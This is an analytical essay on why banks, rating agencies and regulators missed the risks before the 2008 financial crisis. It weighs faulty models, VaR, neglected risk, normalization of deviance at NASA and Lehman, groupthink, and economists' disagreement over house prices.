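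The junior claim is harder to sell because it fails if either bond defaults. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. But the bank can take two junior claims from separate pools and repeat the process. The new senior claim fails only if both junior claims fail, and the chance of that is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6 per cent. In this miniature CDO, the bank has turned two claims that were each riskier than the original bonds into one that seems much safer.

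Real mortgages are not identical, and they are not independent because they share a housing market. Suppose that nine years in ten are good. Each bond has a 5 per cent chance of default in a good year and a 55 per cent chance in a bad one, and defaults within any one year are independent. The average over all years is still 10 per cent (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55). The table gives the chance that each claim fails.

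| Claim | Defaults independent | All bonds default together | Shared housing market, all years | Good years only | Bad years only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bond | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| Junior claim on two bonds | 19% | 10% | 16.8% | 9.8% | 79.8% |
| Senior claim on two bonds | 1% | 10% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 30.3% |
| Senior claim on two junior claims | 3.6% | 10% | 7.2% | 1.0% | 63.6% |

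An analyst whose records cover only good years will conclude that the CDO claim fails about one time in a hundred. In a bad year it fails nearly two times in three, more than twice as often as the ordinary senior claim. The analyst's records and calculations may be accurate, but it is a mistake to assume that they also apply to bad years.

Coval and colleagues found the same fragility in a more realistic simulation. They built 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 per cent chance of defaulting over five years, and assumed that investors would recover half of what a defaulting bond owed. The middle tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6 and 12 per cent and earned the lowest investment-grade rating. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a CDO and sliced it in the same way, and the CDO's middle tranche earned an AAA rating.

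That rating depended on the default rate being 5 per cent. When Coval and colleagues raised it to 7.5 per cent, the AAA tranche fell to the lowest investment-grade rating. At 10 per cent, the tranche lost half its expected value, whereas the senior tranche of an original pool lost only 0.01 per cent. The simulation also made CDOs look safer than they were, because it treated defaults in different pools as unrelated.

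Actual losses followed this pattern. Investors lost money on fewer than 10 per cent of the AAA securities issued in 2006 and backed directly by mortgages, but on about 90 per cent of the AAA tranches of CDOs built from that year's lower-rated mortgage securities.

Foote and colleagues trace the difference to two groups of analysts who worked in the same banks. Mortgage analysts modelled individual borrowers. They knew that people who owe more than their house is worth default more often, so they could estimate what would happen if every house lost a tenth of its value, even though that had not occurred in recent history. CDO analysts came from a business that packaged corporate debt, where past correlations had been a good guide. They measured how closely the prices of default insurance on mortgage securities had moved together and found low correlations. They assumed that these would last,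 although their data contained no nationwide fall in house prices.

Rating agencies had a similar blind spot. In March 2007, staff from the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked the agency Fitch about its model on a conference call. According to the firm's chief executive, Fitch replied that the model assumed house prices would rise by a low or middling single-digit percentage each year, as they had for fifty years. Fitch said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time. If they fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year for a long time, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Fitch's candour makes deliberate deception unlikely, at least by the people on the call. The firm's staff also needed only a few obvious questions to find the model's weak point.

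The agencies earned fees from the banks whose securities they rated. Foote and colleagues answer that the banks paid for the ratings of both kinds of security, and only the CDO ratings failed on a large scale. This is a strong reply if fees influenced both kinds of rating equally, but they may not have. Broer, in *Securitisation Bubbles*, notes that the standard model for these securities depended heavily on a single correlation figure, which analysts often had to choose by judgement because the assets had short histories. A mortgage analyst under pressure could point to thousands of loan records, but a CDO analyst had no comparable evidence that could prove a correlation figure wrong.

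Some agency staff did not believe in the ratings. In emails that the SEC published, one analyst complained that the firm's model missed half the risk of a deal, and that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". We can't infer from so few people what most of their colleagues thought, but someone inside an agency could see the problem, and the ratings went out anyway.

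### Why value at risk stayed low

Banks measured the risk of their trading with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on a stated percentage of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99 per cent is $40 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred. Banks commonly calculate this figure by working out what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days and taking the fifth-worst result.

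Five hundred trading days are about two years, so a bank that made this calculation in the summer of 2006 used only days from the housing boom. Even the fifth-worst day came from a period when the market was doing well. Mortgage securities that seldom traded looked safer still, because their prices appeared stable when nobody updated them.

VaR also let traders take larger positions when markets were calm. Suppose a desk has a VaR limit of $40 million, and its 1-in-100 daily loss is 1 per cent of its holdings. It can hold $4 billion. If markets calm and that loss falls to 0.5 per cent, it can hold $8 billion under the same limit. If the loss then jumps to 2 per cent, the desk stands to lose $160 million on a 1-in-100 day, twice what it would have lost had it stayed at $4 billion.

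VaR also leaves out the size of any loss beyond the threshold. A guarantee with a 2 per cent chance of total loss each year has about a 0.008 per cent chance of total loss on any given day, so on its own it adds nothing to a 99 per cent VaR, however large it is. This made VaR very convenient for a manager who wanted to hide the kind of tail risk that worried Rajan, but it would have given the same reassuring number to a manager who had no such wish.

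#### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 GEO, a hedge fund run by Goldman Sachs, was down 27 per cent since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that Goldman had seen "25-standard deviation moves" on several consecutive days. A standard deviation measures the typical size of a fluctuation. The losses came from computer-driven trading rather than mortgages. Khandani and Lo report that some of the most consistently profitable computer-driven funds had lost between 5 and 30 per cent that month.

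Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* how rare such days should be if losses follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. A loss of at least two standard deviations should occur on one trading day in 44, a loss of at least five on one day in about 14,000 years, and a loss of at least 25 on one day in about 10^135 years. They concluded that Goldman had been either unbelievably unlucky or incompetent.

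They dismissed the defence that real markets have "fat tails", meaning more extreme days than the bell curve allows, because multiplying the probability of a 25-standard-deviation loss by 10^100 would still leave it negligible. But a fat-tailed distribution can raise that probability by much more. Under Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians often use, such a loss should happen about once in 300 years. Extreme days also tend to cluster, so several in a row would not be so strange. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of distribution, and the calculation is better evidence against the bell curve than against Goldman's claim of bad luck.

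*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this point with what it calls Wittgenstein's ruler, the idea that an absurd measurement is evidence about the ruler rather than the table. Suppose you allow only a one in a million chance that the bell curve is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a loss of ten standard deviations happens on one day in 10,000. If the bell curve is right, the chance of such a loss is about 8 in 10^24. After a single such loss, the curve is more than ten trillion times as likely to be wrong as right.

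The book's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. The fund collapsed in 1998, and at least two partners described its losses as a ten-standard-deviation event. The financial industry had therefore seen a famous failure of this kind nine years before Viniar spoke.

Kay reads Viniar more charitably, as using statistical jargon to say that prices had moved far more than his risk managers had ever seen. Salmon, in *One Question for David Viniar*, objected that the markets had been volatile that month but not outrageously so. If Salmon is right, the bank's model must have been based on an unusually quiet period. Kay (2015), in *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models*, recounts that Viniar's successor said something similar in January 2015, when the Swiss central bank stopped holding down the franc and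 Goldman recorded what he called a 20-standard-deviation move. The franc had looked safe in recent data, as any currency does while a central bank holds it steady.

Viniar's remark is only modest evidence that Goldman had trusted its model, because he made it after the losses, when blaming extraordinary bad luck was useful to him.

### What UBS told its shareholders

UBS, the Swiss bank, published a report on its mortgage losses in April 2008. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, it was based on an account that the bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared for the Swiss regulator, with help from two law firms and PricewaterhouseCoopers. A bank facing angry shareholders would rather admit to poor risk control than to bad faith, so there is reason to treat the report with some caution. But much of what it describes is hard to explain unless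 people at UBS thought the securities were safe.

UBS kept a reserve of assets that it could sell quickly in an emergency. In late 2002 its credit officers downgraded Japan, so the traders who managed the reserve had to cut their holdings of Japanese government bonds. In *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, Varma points to the report's account that they began buying American asset-backed securities instead. Those securities became one of the two main sources of the bank's losses. The traders would not have chosen them for an emergency reserve if they had expected a collapse.

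The other source was a CDO desk of 35 to 40 people, which accounted for about $12 billion of write-downs in 2007, two-thirds of the bank's total. The desk held "super senior" tranches, which ranked above even the AAA ones. According to a press account reproduced in iTulip's *UBS gives a candid account of where it all went wrong*, the bank hedged only 2 to 4 per cent of many of these positions. On a $10 billion holding, protection for 3 per cent covers at most $300 million, so if the holding loses a fifth of its value, the bank must bear at least $1.7 billion of the $2 billion loss.

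The AAA ratings also led UBS to treat CDOs more generously when it calculated VaR. One mistaken judgement entered the bank's controls twice, through the rating and through the bank's own VaR. A risk manager might have taken their agreement as confirmation, even though VaR depended on the rating.

UBS stopped including American mortgages in its daily VaR in early 2008, saying that VaR did not adequately measure the risk of positions that are hard to sell. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports that the change cut the published figure from 665 million Swiss francs to 306 million. Losses still exceeded VaR on 11 days that quarter, though a 99 per cent measure should be exceeded on fewer than one day in sixty. The bank was right about VaR's limits, but it still owned the mortgages, and removing them made its reported risk look less than half as large.

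Two other findings fit the sincere view less well. In 2007, UBS's own analysts were warning about subprime mortgages while its CDO and mortgage desks were asking for higher risk limits, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. Swissinfo's *UBS report details bank's failings* lists a culture of maximizing revenue and an unbalanced pay system among the causes UBS admitted. The bank tended to choose cheaper hedges over complete ones, which would have used up much of the profit. The desk may have believed in the AAA rating, but it also had strong financial reasons not to test that belief.

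### Neglected risk

The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, at first with Robert Vishny, developed a general theory of this kind of error. They argue that people judging an investment think mainly of the outcomes that recent experience brings to mind and neglect others, even those that older data would have revealed. After several good years, they neglect the possibility of a crash. Bankers then create securities that are safe in every outcome investors consider. The bankers need not deceive anyone, because they neglect the same risk.

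Suppose a security pays $100 unless house prices fall nationwide, in which case it pays $70. If the chance of a fall is 10 per cent, the security is worth $97 on average. Investors who neglect that possibility will pay $100, as they would for a government bond, and will buy far more than they otherwise would. They overpay by only 3 per cent, but a loss of that size destroys 90 per cent of a firm's capital if the firm is leveraged 30 to 1. The price can drop as soon as investors remember the risk, before any borrower misses a payment.

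This partly answers Bernanke's August 2007 question about why paper wealth had fallen so much more than the expected subprime losses. Investors were changing their minds about everything that resembled a subprime security, including securities that would eventually pay in full.

Gennaioli and Shleifer base the theory largely on surveys and forecasts. In Case and Shiller's surveys, home buyers during the boom expected prices to keep rising quickly for years. After profits had grown, finance chiefs of large companies tended to expect further growth. Professional forecasters of credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, were too optimistic after quiet periods. Their errors were predictable, which they would not have been if the forecasters had merely been unlucky.

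Survey respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately, and they may not act on their answers. The answers are still useful here because most of these people earned no fees from CDOs. A home buyer who paid too much in 2006 was risking his own savings, and he made much the same mistake as the bankers. People could therefore make this mistake without fees or bonuses, though these may have made it larger and harder to correct among those who received them.

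The Lehman estimates fit the theory only in part. The analysts named a scenario in which prices fell and gave it a probability, but they did not include a fall as large as the one that happened. The CDO analysts are a better example, because their method did not allow for a nationwide fall.

The theory is less able to explain why people with the same information neglected different risks. Mortgage analysts at UBS gave a presentation in September 2005 subtitled "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices". They published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB-rated securities used to make CDOs, while the bank was creating CDOs and keeping many of them. Foote and colleagues suggest that those who saw the danger may have had no reason to speak up, or that nobody listened. Neglected risk can explain what the CDO desk believed, but not why UBS followed the desk's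 view rather than the mortgage analysts' when deciding what to buy.

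## The view that warning signs came to seem normal

The mortgage analysts at UBS published their warnings while others at the bank kept buying. Bonuses or a bad model could explain that, but so could habit. People in an organization may notice a warning, discuss it and take what seems a sensible precaution. If no harm follows, they worry a little less about the next one, until eventually the same warning alarms nobody even though the danger is just as large.

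### What Vaughan found at NASA

The best-known study of this process is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. It concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on 28 January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing has yet gone wrong.

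The same sequence recurred for years at NASA, the American space agency. A test or a returning shuttle showed that the joint around the seals was not working as intended. Engineers officially acknowledged the problem, studied it and explained it. NASA then formally accepted the risk, and the next shuttle flew and came home. Each review compared the latest result with what the previous review had accepted, so a standard that was conservative in 1977 had become very risky by 1986. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one repair, a heat-resistant putty that engineers added as an extra sealant. Because the shuttle kept returning, the repairs seemed to work.

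Small steps of this kind add up quickly. If reviewers each time accept a result up to 10 per cent worse than the last one, after six reviews they could be accepting a result 77 per cent worse than the original.

Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules. She told Times Higher Education that the apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", and that the presidential commission on the accident had misjudged them. Before the last launch, some engineers warned that the weather was too cold, but they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. After so many safe flights, the people who wanted to stop the launch had to prove it was dangerous, whereas a stricter organization would have required proof that it was safe.

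Normalization should leave different records from greed or honest error. A greedy banker knows that a loan is bad and buys it anyway, so investigators should find private admissions and attempts to hide the facts. A banker with a wrong model sees a low estimate of risk and has no warning to ignore. Under normalization, a measurement exceeds a limit that the organization set for itself, and people openly record and explain the breach. Investigators should find a series of waivers and revised limits, each with a stated reason and slightly looser than the last, and objections that faded as the exceptions became routine.

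### Lehman's limits

*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) drew on interviews with more than 250 people and about 34 million pages of documents. It found that Lehman had a large risk staff and detailed limits. Valukas told the U.S. House of Representatives that Lehman's models had calculated risk correctly and had produced accurate warnings that the firm was taking too much. Faulty measurement therefore cannot explain why Lehman ignored these warnings.

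Lehman's main limit concerned what it called risk appetite, the amount it could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. Staff calculated the firm's risk every day and compared it with the limit. Lehman told the SEC in writing that nobody could exceed this limit under any circumstances.

In 2006, Lehman's managers decided to invest more of the firm's own money for the long term in commercial property, loans for corporate buyouts, and stakes in companies. Until then, Lehman had mostly bought assets to resell. The table shows how the limit changed.

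| Date | Lehman's position | What Lehman did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | Managers want faster growth | Raised the limit from $2.3bn to $3.3bn |
| Early 2007 | Lehman uses the whole $3.3bn within a few months | Kept expanding |
| May to August 2007 | A large property deal, Archstone, would put it over the limit | Left the riskiest part of the deal out of the calculation |
| Autumn 2007 | Over the limit once the calculation includes Archstone | Raised the limit again |
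| October 2007 | More than 20% over the new limit | Told the SEC |
| December 2007 | Still over the limit | Raised the limit to $4.0bn |

In May 2007, Lehman agreed to help buy Archstone, a company that owned more than 88,000 apartments, in a deal worth about $22 billion. Lehman's commitment included about $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", an ownership stake that it planned to resell within months. Lehman left this part of the commitment out of its risk figures until August.

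The later increases look like normalization, since Lehman moved the limit to fit what it had already done. The increase of December 2006 fits that explanation less well, because it was a jump of 43 per cent and people argued about it. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, wanted a limit of $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion. An internal plan from March 2006 had called for risk appetite to grow by 15 per cent a year, which would have given about $2.65 billion. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit, and under the old method the new limit would have been several hundred million dollars lower. The change of method suggests that managers were still aware of the old standard when they exceeded it.

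A separate limit restricted the size of any single buyout loan. Lehman stopped enforcing it in late 2006 because the firm was losing business as a result. By July 2007 Lehman had made about 30 commitments that exceeded the permitted loss of $250 million, some by a factor of six. On 24 of its largest deals, it had committed roughly $10 billion more than the limit allowed. Staff then proposed raising the permitted loss to $400 million, which would have cut the number of deals over the limit from about 30 to nine without changing any loan's terms.

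The commercial property group also had a cap on its total holdings. Lehman raised the cap from $36.5 billion in early 2007 to $60.5 billion a year later. Even so, the group exceeded it by $0.6 billion, $3.8 billion and $5.2 billion in three successive quarters. Managers eventually decided not to hold the group to any risk appetite limit.

Lehman's managers had some reason to think this was safe. They had expanded during earlier downturns, when competitors were retreating, and had done well. When the subprime market weakened, they saw another such opportunity and did not expect the trouble to spread to commercial property. Past success made the warning signs seem normal, as the shuttle's safe returns had at NASA. But the managers gave profit as their reason for ignoring the loan limit, so the decision also supports the incentive theory.

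### What the stress tests left out

Lehman's stress tests are a clearer case of drift. Every month its staff estimated what the firm would lose in 13 or 14 scenarios of severe market falls, including a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. These tests were separate from the official liquidity tests that Lehman failed in 2008. When Lehman adopted the stress tests in about 2005, it included only assets that traded regularly. It left out commercial property and private equity because they could not easily be sold in a short crisis and the firm owned little of either.

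That exception was reasonable in 2005 but became unreasonable as Lehman bought more of these assets. Nobody had to break a rule or make a new decision for this to happen. In February 2007, a draft internal audit recommended that the tests cover the main risks in the firm's portfolio, including assets that were hard to sell. Risk managers discussed the change several times, but the firm took no significant steps until 2008. Until late 2007, the tests also left out, apparently by accident, buyout loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made.

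In June 2008 Lehman's staff experimented with including the property and private equity holdings that its regular tests left out. One experiment estimated a loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from those holdings. Another estimated $13.4 billion, with $10.9 billion from those holdings. The regular tests had therefore left out about four fifths of the possible loss. By then Lehman already owned the assets, and nobody showed the results to its senior managers.

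The board's finance and risk committee first received a document mentioning the exclusions in January 2008. None of the directors Valukas asked remembered noticing the mention. Some said the exclusions had seemed reasonable, and one said he would have wanted to know if they were important.

### How the risk officer lost influence

Antoncic's objections did not fade, although the theory predicts that they would. The overall limit for 2007 was apparently a compromise between her and other senior managers, though it was much higher than she wanted. She also argued for keeping the limit on single loans, but Lehman's leaders overruled her. When Steven Berkenfeld, who chaired the committee that reviewed buyout loans, told her that he liked all the deals under consideration, she replied that he could like one or another, but not all of them at once. The risk managers said that they had very little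 influence over Archstone.

Antoncic's position was also weak. Valukas told Congress that Lehman's risk staff reported to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007, although SEC rules called for them to be independent. Press reports later claimed that Lehman had removed Antoncic in 2007 because she opposed its growing risks. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, a risk manager wrote in an email that his department had "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm".

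Michael Gelband, who ran Lehman's bond division, opposed several of the buyout loans. Lehman replaced him in May 2007, partly because he was not expanding the business quickly enough. Richard Fuld, the chief executive, thought Gelband's division was objecting because it had to hold the loans but received credit for only half the income. Lehman's internal accounts did work that way, so the explanation was plausible, but it also let Fuld treat a warning about risk as a dispute over income.

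These disputes suggest that Lehman's leaders overrode people who still saw the danger, rather than that everyone gradually stopped seeing it. An email from the summer of 2007 also shows that Ian Lowitt, a senior executive, still understood the purpose of risk limits. Worried that Lehman might not be able to fund everything it had promised, he wrote that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits".

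Lehman's behaviour in 2008 fits normalization even less. The firm used an accounting device called Repo 105 to take assets off its balance sheet temporarily at the end of each quarter. At the end of May 2008 this removed about $50 billion and let Lehman report net leverage of 12.1 when the true figure was 13.9. It would also have improved the second-quarter leverage ratio that William Dudley told the FOMC he thought was pretty good. Lehman's own accounting staff called the device a gimmick, and the firm did not disclose it, though it would have had little reason to hide something it had come to regard as normal.

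The SEC's staff may be a better example than Lehman's own managers. When they learned in October 2007 that Lehman was more than 20 per cent over a limit the firm had described as absolute, they asked only whether it had reported the breach to the right people internally. By then they were checking Lehman's procedures instead of how much risk it was taking. However, the SEC told Valukas that it did not second-guess business decisions that had gone through the proper channels. If that had always been its policy, its standard was low from the start and did not drift.

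The Office of Thrift Supervision, which also oversaw part of the group, objected to the same breaches. It noticed them during its 2007 review and began examining Lehman's property business in July 2008, about ten weeks before the bankruptcy. It concluded that Lehman was "materially overexposed" to commercial property and had major failings in its risk management. The examination came too late to matter much, but it shows that an official looking at the same limits could still recognize a warning.

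### The examiner's legal judgement

The Los Angeles Times' *Lehman's collapse was all its own fault* criticized these decisions, comparing the stress tests to counting calories but leaving out the cupcakes. The Economist (2010) reported that for several months in 2007, directors did not know Lehman had exceeded its risk appetite limit.

Valukas's legal conclusions were milder. He found no "colorable" claims, meaning claims with enough credible evidence for a court to uphold them, against Lehman's officers or directors over the risks they took. The law of Delaware, where Lehman was incorporated, protects business decisions unless they are reckless or irrational. Lehman had set the risk limits for its own use, and its managers were legally free to exceed them. He also found that managers had clearly told the board, more than once, that the firm was taking more risk and had exceeded its overall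 limit, though they left out details such as the size and length of the breaches. He did find colorable claims against Fuld and three finance chiefs over the failure to disclose Repo 105.

The legal judgement leaves open whether the decisions were wise. Valukas told Congress that Lehman had adjusted its limits to suit its business goals until the limits became meaningless. But he also said that its managers had knowingly exceeded them because they wrongly expected the deals to make money. On this evidence, normalization explains the stress tests well and helps to explain why raising a limit became the usual response to a breach, but it does not explain why Lehman decided to take much more risk in the first place.

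### The Federal Reserve and the IMF

Central bankers are a useful comparison because they had no deals to lose. In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), the sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz studied transcripts of FOMC meetings using close reading and topic modelling, a statistical method that sorts text into subjects by which words tend to occur together. They found that members usually interpreted uncomfortable facts in a positive light and treated anomalies as marginal or normal.

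The three sociologists traced this to macroeconomic theory, the committee's main way of making sense of events. The theory made it hard for members to connect foreclosures with the securities banks had built from mortgages, and those securities with a threat to the whole economy. This part of their explanation is closer to the view that people trusted wrong models. The committee had no written limit that it kept relaxing, and it changed its public view of the risks within ten days once lenders began to flee in August 2007. Members who had slowly grown used to financial runs would probably have taken longer to react.

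The International Monetary Fund, which monitors its member countries' economies, also missed the danger. Its Independent Evaluation Office reviewed the fund's work from 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The evaluators blamed a high degree of groupthink, a belief that a major crisis in a large rich country was unlikely, poor analytical methods, weak internal governance and a lack of incentives to express contrary views. They thought political constraints might also have played some part. Rajan was the fund's chief economist when he spoke at Jackson Hole, but the evaluators found that his concerns did not influence the fund's programme of work.

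The evaluation gives so many causes that it supports nearly every theory of the crisis to some extent. Its most useful evidence is Rajan's case, because he held a senior post and had stated his warning publicly. The fund had enough information to follow up his warning, but someone had to decide that the subject deserved staff and time.

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term groupthink in 1972 for a cluster of symptoms that includes overconfidence, self-censorship and pressure on dissenters. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, social scientists attributed the disaster to groupthink until Vaughan's book appeared. Normalization is related, but it takes repeated decisions, whereas groupthink can happen in a single meeting. Normalization can also happen even where people feel free to speak.

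### Why denial might spread

Neither concept explains well why intelligent people would keep ignoring evidence when doing so could ruin them. The economist Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* offers a reason. In his model, people care about what will happen to them, but they also enjoy hope and suffer from dread while they wait. Someone who receives bad news can accept it and act on it, or ignore it and feel better for a while at the risk of making a serious mistake. The choice depends on what everyone else is doing.

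Suppose two managers at a bank both learn that mortgage securities are likely to fall in value. Each manager who keeps buying will lose $10 and cost his colleague $10. If the news had been good, each would have expected to gain $10. Suppose every dollar a manager expects to gain or lose also brings him 60 cents' worth of pleasure or worry in the meantime. A manager in denial fully believes that the news is good, so he keeps buying and gets $6 worth of pleasure from expecting a $10 gain.

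| | Colleague accepts the news and stops | Colleague is in denial and keeps buying |
|---|---|---|
| Manager accepts the news and stops | 0 | −10 loss − 6 worry = **−16** |
| Manager is in denial and keeps buying | −10 loss + 6 hope = **−4** | −20 loss + 6 hope = **−14** |

The manager does better to be realistic if his colleague is, but if his colleague is in denial, accepting the truth means facing a loss he cannot prevent, so denial becomes more comfortable. The same two people with the same information can therefore end up both realistic or both deluded. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It happens only when other people's mistakes hurt you. If their optimism benefits you, the bad news is easier to accept, and denial tends to limit itself.

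A boss's mistakes usually hurt the staff more than the staff's mistakes hurt the boss, so the model predicts that beliefs will spread down a hierarchy. Markets can behave similarly. Investors who keep buying after bad news push the eventual price lower. That makes further purchases less attractive, but it also increases the loss that everyone would have to admit on what they already own. Lehman's holdings of assets that were hard to sell doubled from $86.9 billion to $174.6 billion between late 2006 and early 2008, so admitting the problem became more painful over that period.

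Experiments support the psychological assumption. Bénabou cites two studies in which people received information about how their intelligence test scores ranked against others'. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the ranks were random and did not reflect their performance.

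Findings from intelligence tests may not apply to banks. Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and he relies on case studies of NASA, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and others. Lehman fits his prediction about hierarchies only partly, because Antoncic and Gelband worked close to the top and did not adopt Fuld's view. His analysis of dissent fits better, because Lehman had given its risk officer no protection for bringing bad news. He shows that members of an organization may all benefit from agreeing in advance to protect people who bring such news, even though they would all prefer to ignore those people once it arrives.

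### Whether anyone can recognize it beforehand

Critics can object that investigators find normalization only after a disaster. Every large organization grants exceptions and revises its limits, and most of the time no harm follows. If Lehman's bets had paid off, people might have praised the same decisions as flexible management.

The label is also easy to apply loosely. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safety of AI systems, treats 2008 as following a pattern similar to Challenger's. But it describes new financial products that gave people an incentive and a means to hide risk, which sounds more like the incentive theory. It also notes that people often study accidents in hindsight.

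Suppose 65 out of 100 banks raise their limits after exceeding them, and five of those 65 later fail. An investigator who studies only the failures will find raised limits every time. Yet 60 banks also raised their limits and survived, so a raised limit was followed by failure in only about 8 per cent of cases. To learn whether raising limits is dangerous, the investigator would also have to study the 35 banks that kept theirs. No report like Valukas's exists for the banks that survived, including those that cut their exposure in time, because courts appoint bankruptcy examiners only for firms that fail.

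Vaughan's theory can be partly defended. In 2003, seven years after her book, NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, and the official inquiry again blamed the agency's culture and optimistic thinking. This suggests that she had identified a lasting weakness at NASA, although investigators again pointed it out only after people had died.

Three kinds of evidence would count against normalization in a particular case. If people hid what they were doing, they probably still knew it broke the standard. A sudden large change after an open argument looks more like a deliberate choice than gradual drift. If similar organizations relaxed their standards just as much without harm, the relaxation may not have been dangerous. Lehman's record contains the first two, and nobody has gathered enough evidence to judge the third.

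An organization can also check for drift as it happens by measuring itself against its original standard as well as its current one. In October 2007 Lehman was more than 20 per cent over its latest limit and more than 70 per cent over the $2.3 billion limit of a year earlier.

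## The view that no usable warning existed

Explanations based on pay, faulty models or habit all assume that somebody had a warning worth heeding, which many of the people in charge deny. Bernanke and Lloyd Blankfein, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, were among the witnesses who told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that nobody could have prevented the crisis, according to CBS News' *Panel*. Henry Paulson has since called such crises unpredictable in their cause, timing and severity, and Geithner wrote that nobody can reliably anticipate them. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) cites both men and disagrees with them. Greenspan had taken a similar position before the worst of the boom, saying in 2002 that it was hard "to definitively identify a bubble until after the fact", as quoted in The Business Times' *Why the AI boom may pose more peril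 to US markets*.

These men had an obvious interest in believing this, but there is independent evidence on their side.

### What economists thought about house prices

Gerardi, Foote and Willen (2010), in *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, reviewed what economists had written about American house prices during the boom. They are the three Federal Reserve economists whose later paper reprinted Lehman's loss estimates. They found some pessimists, some optimists, and a larger group of agnostics.

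Dean Baker, an economist at a Washington think tank, was one of the first pessimists. In 2002 he pointed out that since 1995 house prices had risen by almost 30 per cent after inflation, while rents had risen by only about 10 per cent. A record share of rental homes was empty, so a shortage of housing could not easily explain the prices. He concluded that people were buying because they expected prices to keep rising.

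The optimists' best reply came from Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai in 2005. They argued that buyers should compare a year's rent with a year's cost of owning, which economists call the user cost. It includes interest, property tax, maintenance and an allowance for risk, minus tax breaks and the expected rise in the home's value. If *R* is the annual rent and *u* is the user cost as a share of the price, a fair price is *R*/*u*. A house that rents for $12,000 a year is worth $240,000 when the user cost is 5 per cent. If interest rates fall and the user cost drops to 4 per cent, the house is worth $300,000, so its price can rise by a quarter without a bubble. Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai applied this method to 46 metropolitan areas and found that in most of them the cost of owning relative to renting was no higher in 2004 than its average over the previous 25 years.

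This argument exposed a real flaw in comparing prices with rents alone. But even if a price was reasonable on the day of the sale, a loan with no down payment could still be dangerous for the lender. If the user cost in the example later rises to 6 per cent, the fair price falls to $200,000, a third less than the buyer paid.

The agnostics often had alarming figures. Morris Davis, Andreas Lehnert and Robert Martin calculated that annual rents had mostly stayed between 5 and 5.5 per cent of house prices from 1960 to 1995, but had dropped to 3.5 per cent by the end of 2006. They said that if the ratio returned to 5 per cent by mid-2012, prices might fall by 3 per cent a year, depending on rents. The estimate holds only if rents grow by about 3.5 per cent a year. If rents did not grow, prices would have to fall by 30 per cent in total. Their figures therefore allowed for a fall close to the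 one that happened, though they did not predict it.

Gerardi and colleagues explain this reluctance partly by economists' training. In standard theory, investors bet against an obviously overpriced asset until its price falls, so anyone who claims to see a bubble needs strong evidence. John Paulson reasoned that prices had to return to their old trend, an argument that Gerardi and colleagues say would have earned a zero in an undergraduate finance exam. Yet his funds made a fortune by acting on it. One success doesn't prove that he had a reliable method, but the theory is a poor guide to a market in which few people can bet against a house.

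The pessimists also made mistakes. Paul Krugman argued in August 2005 that bubbles form on the coasts, where it is hard to build, yet some of the largest price swings were in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which had plenty of land. Baker was right about the bubble but very early. On the FHFA's index, house prices at the end of 2008 were still about 22 per cent higher than at the end of 2002, even after two years of decline, so a family that took his advice and waited to buy could still have doubted it six years later.

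Gerardi and colleagues conclude that the research available in 2006 could not settle the argument about house prices. They still say that a robust financial institution must be able to withstand a 30 per cent fall in prices, even if no plausible model can generate one, and that larger down payments would protect homeowners. To follow this advice, a bank only had to accept that informed people disagreed.

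### The analysts who covered Lehman

The evidence on Lehman is more striking because it runs almost up to the bankruptcy. IESE Business School's *Lehman Brothers collapse* (2012) describes how Pablo Fernández, a finance professor at the school, studied 106 analysts' reports published between January and September 2008. About 65 per cent of the reports recommended buying Lehman's shares, and all but one of the rest recommended holding them. The author of the one report that recommended selling thought the shares were only about $5 too expensive. Lehman kept an A credit rating until the day it failed. Since March, the price of insurance against its default had settled at about the same level as for Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs.

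Fernández mocks the "a posteriori prophets" who praised Lehman's managers in good times and later called its failure obvious. He says anyone who claims to have foreseen the failure but did not become a millionaire has no credibility.

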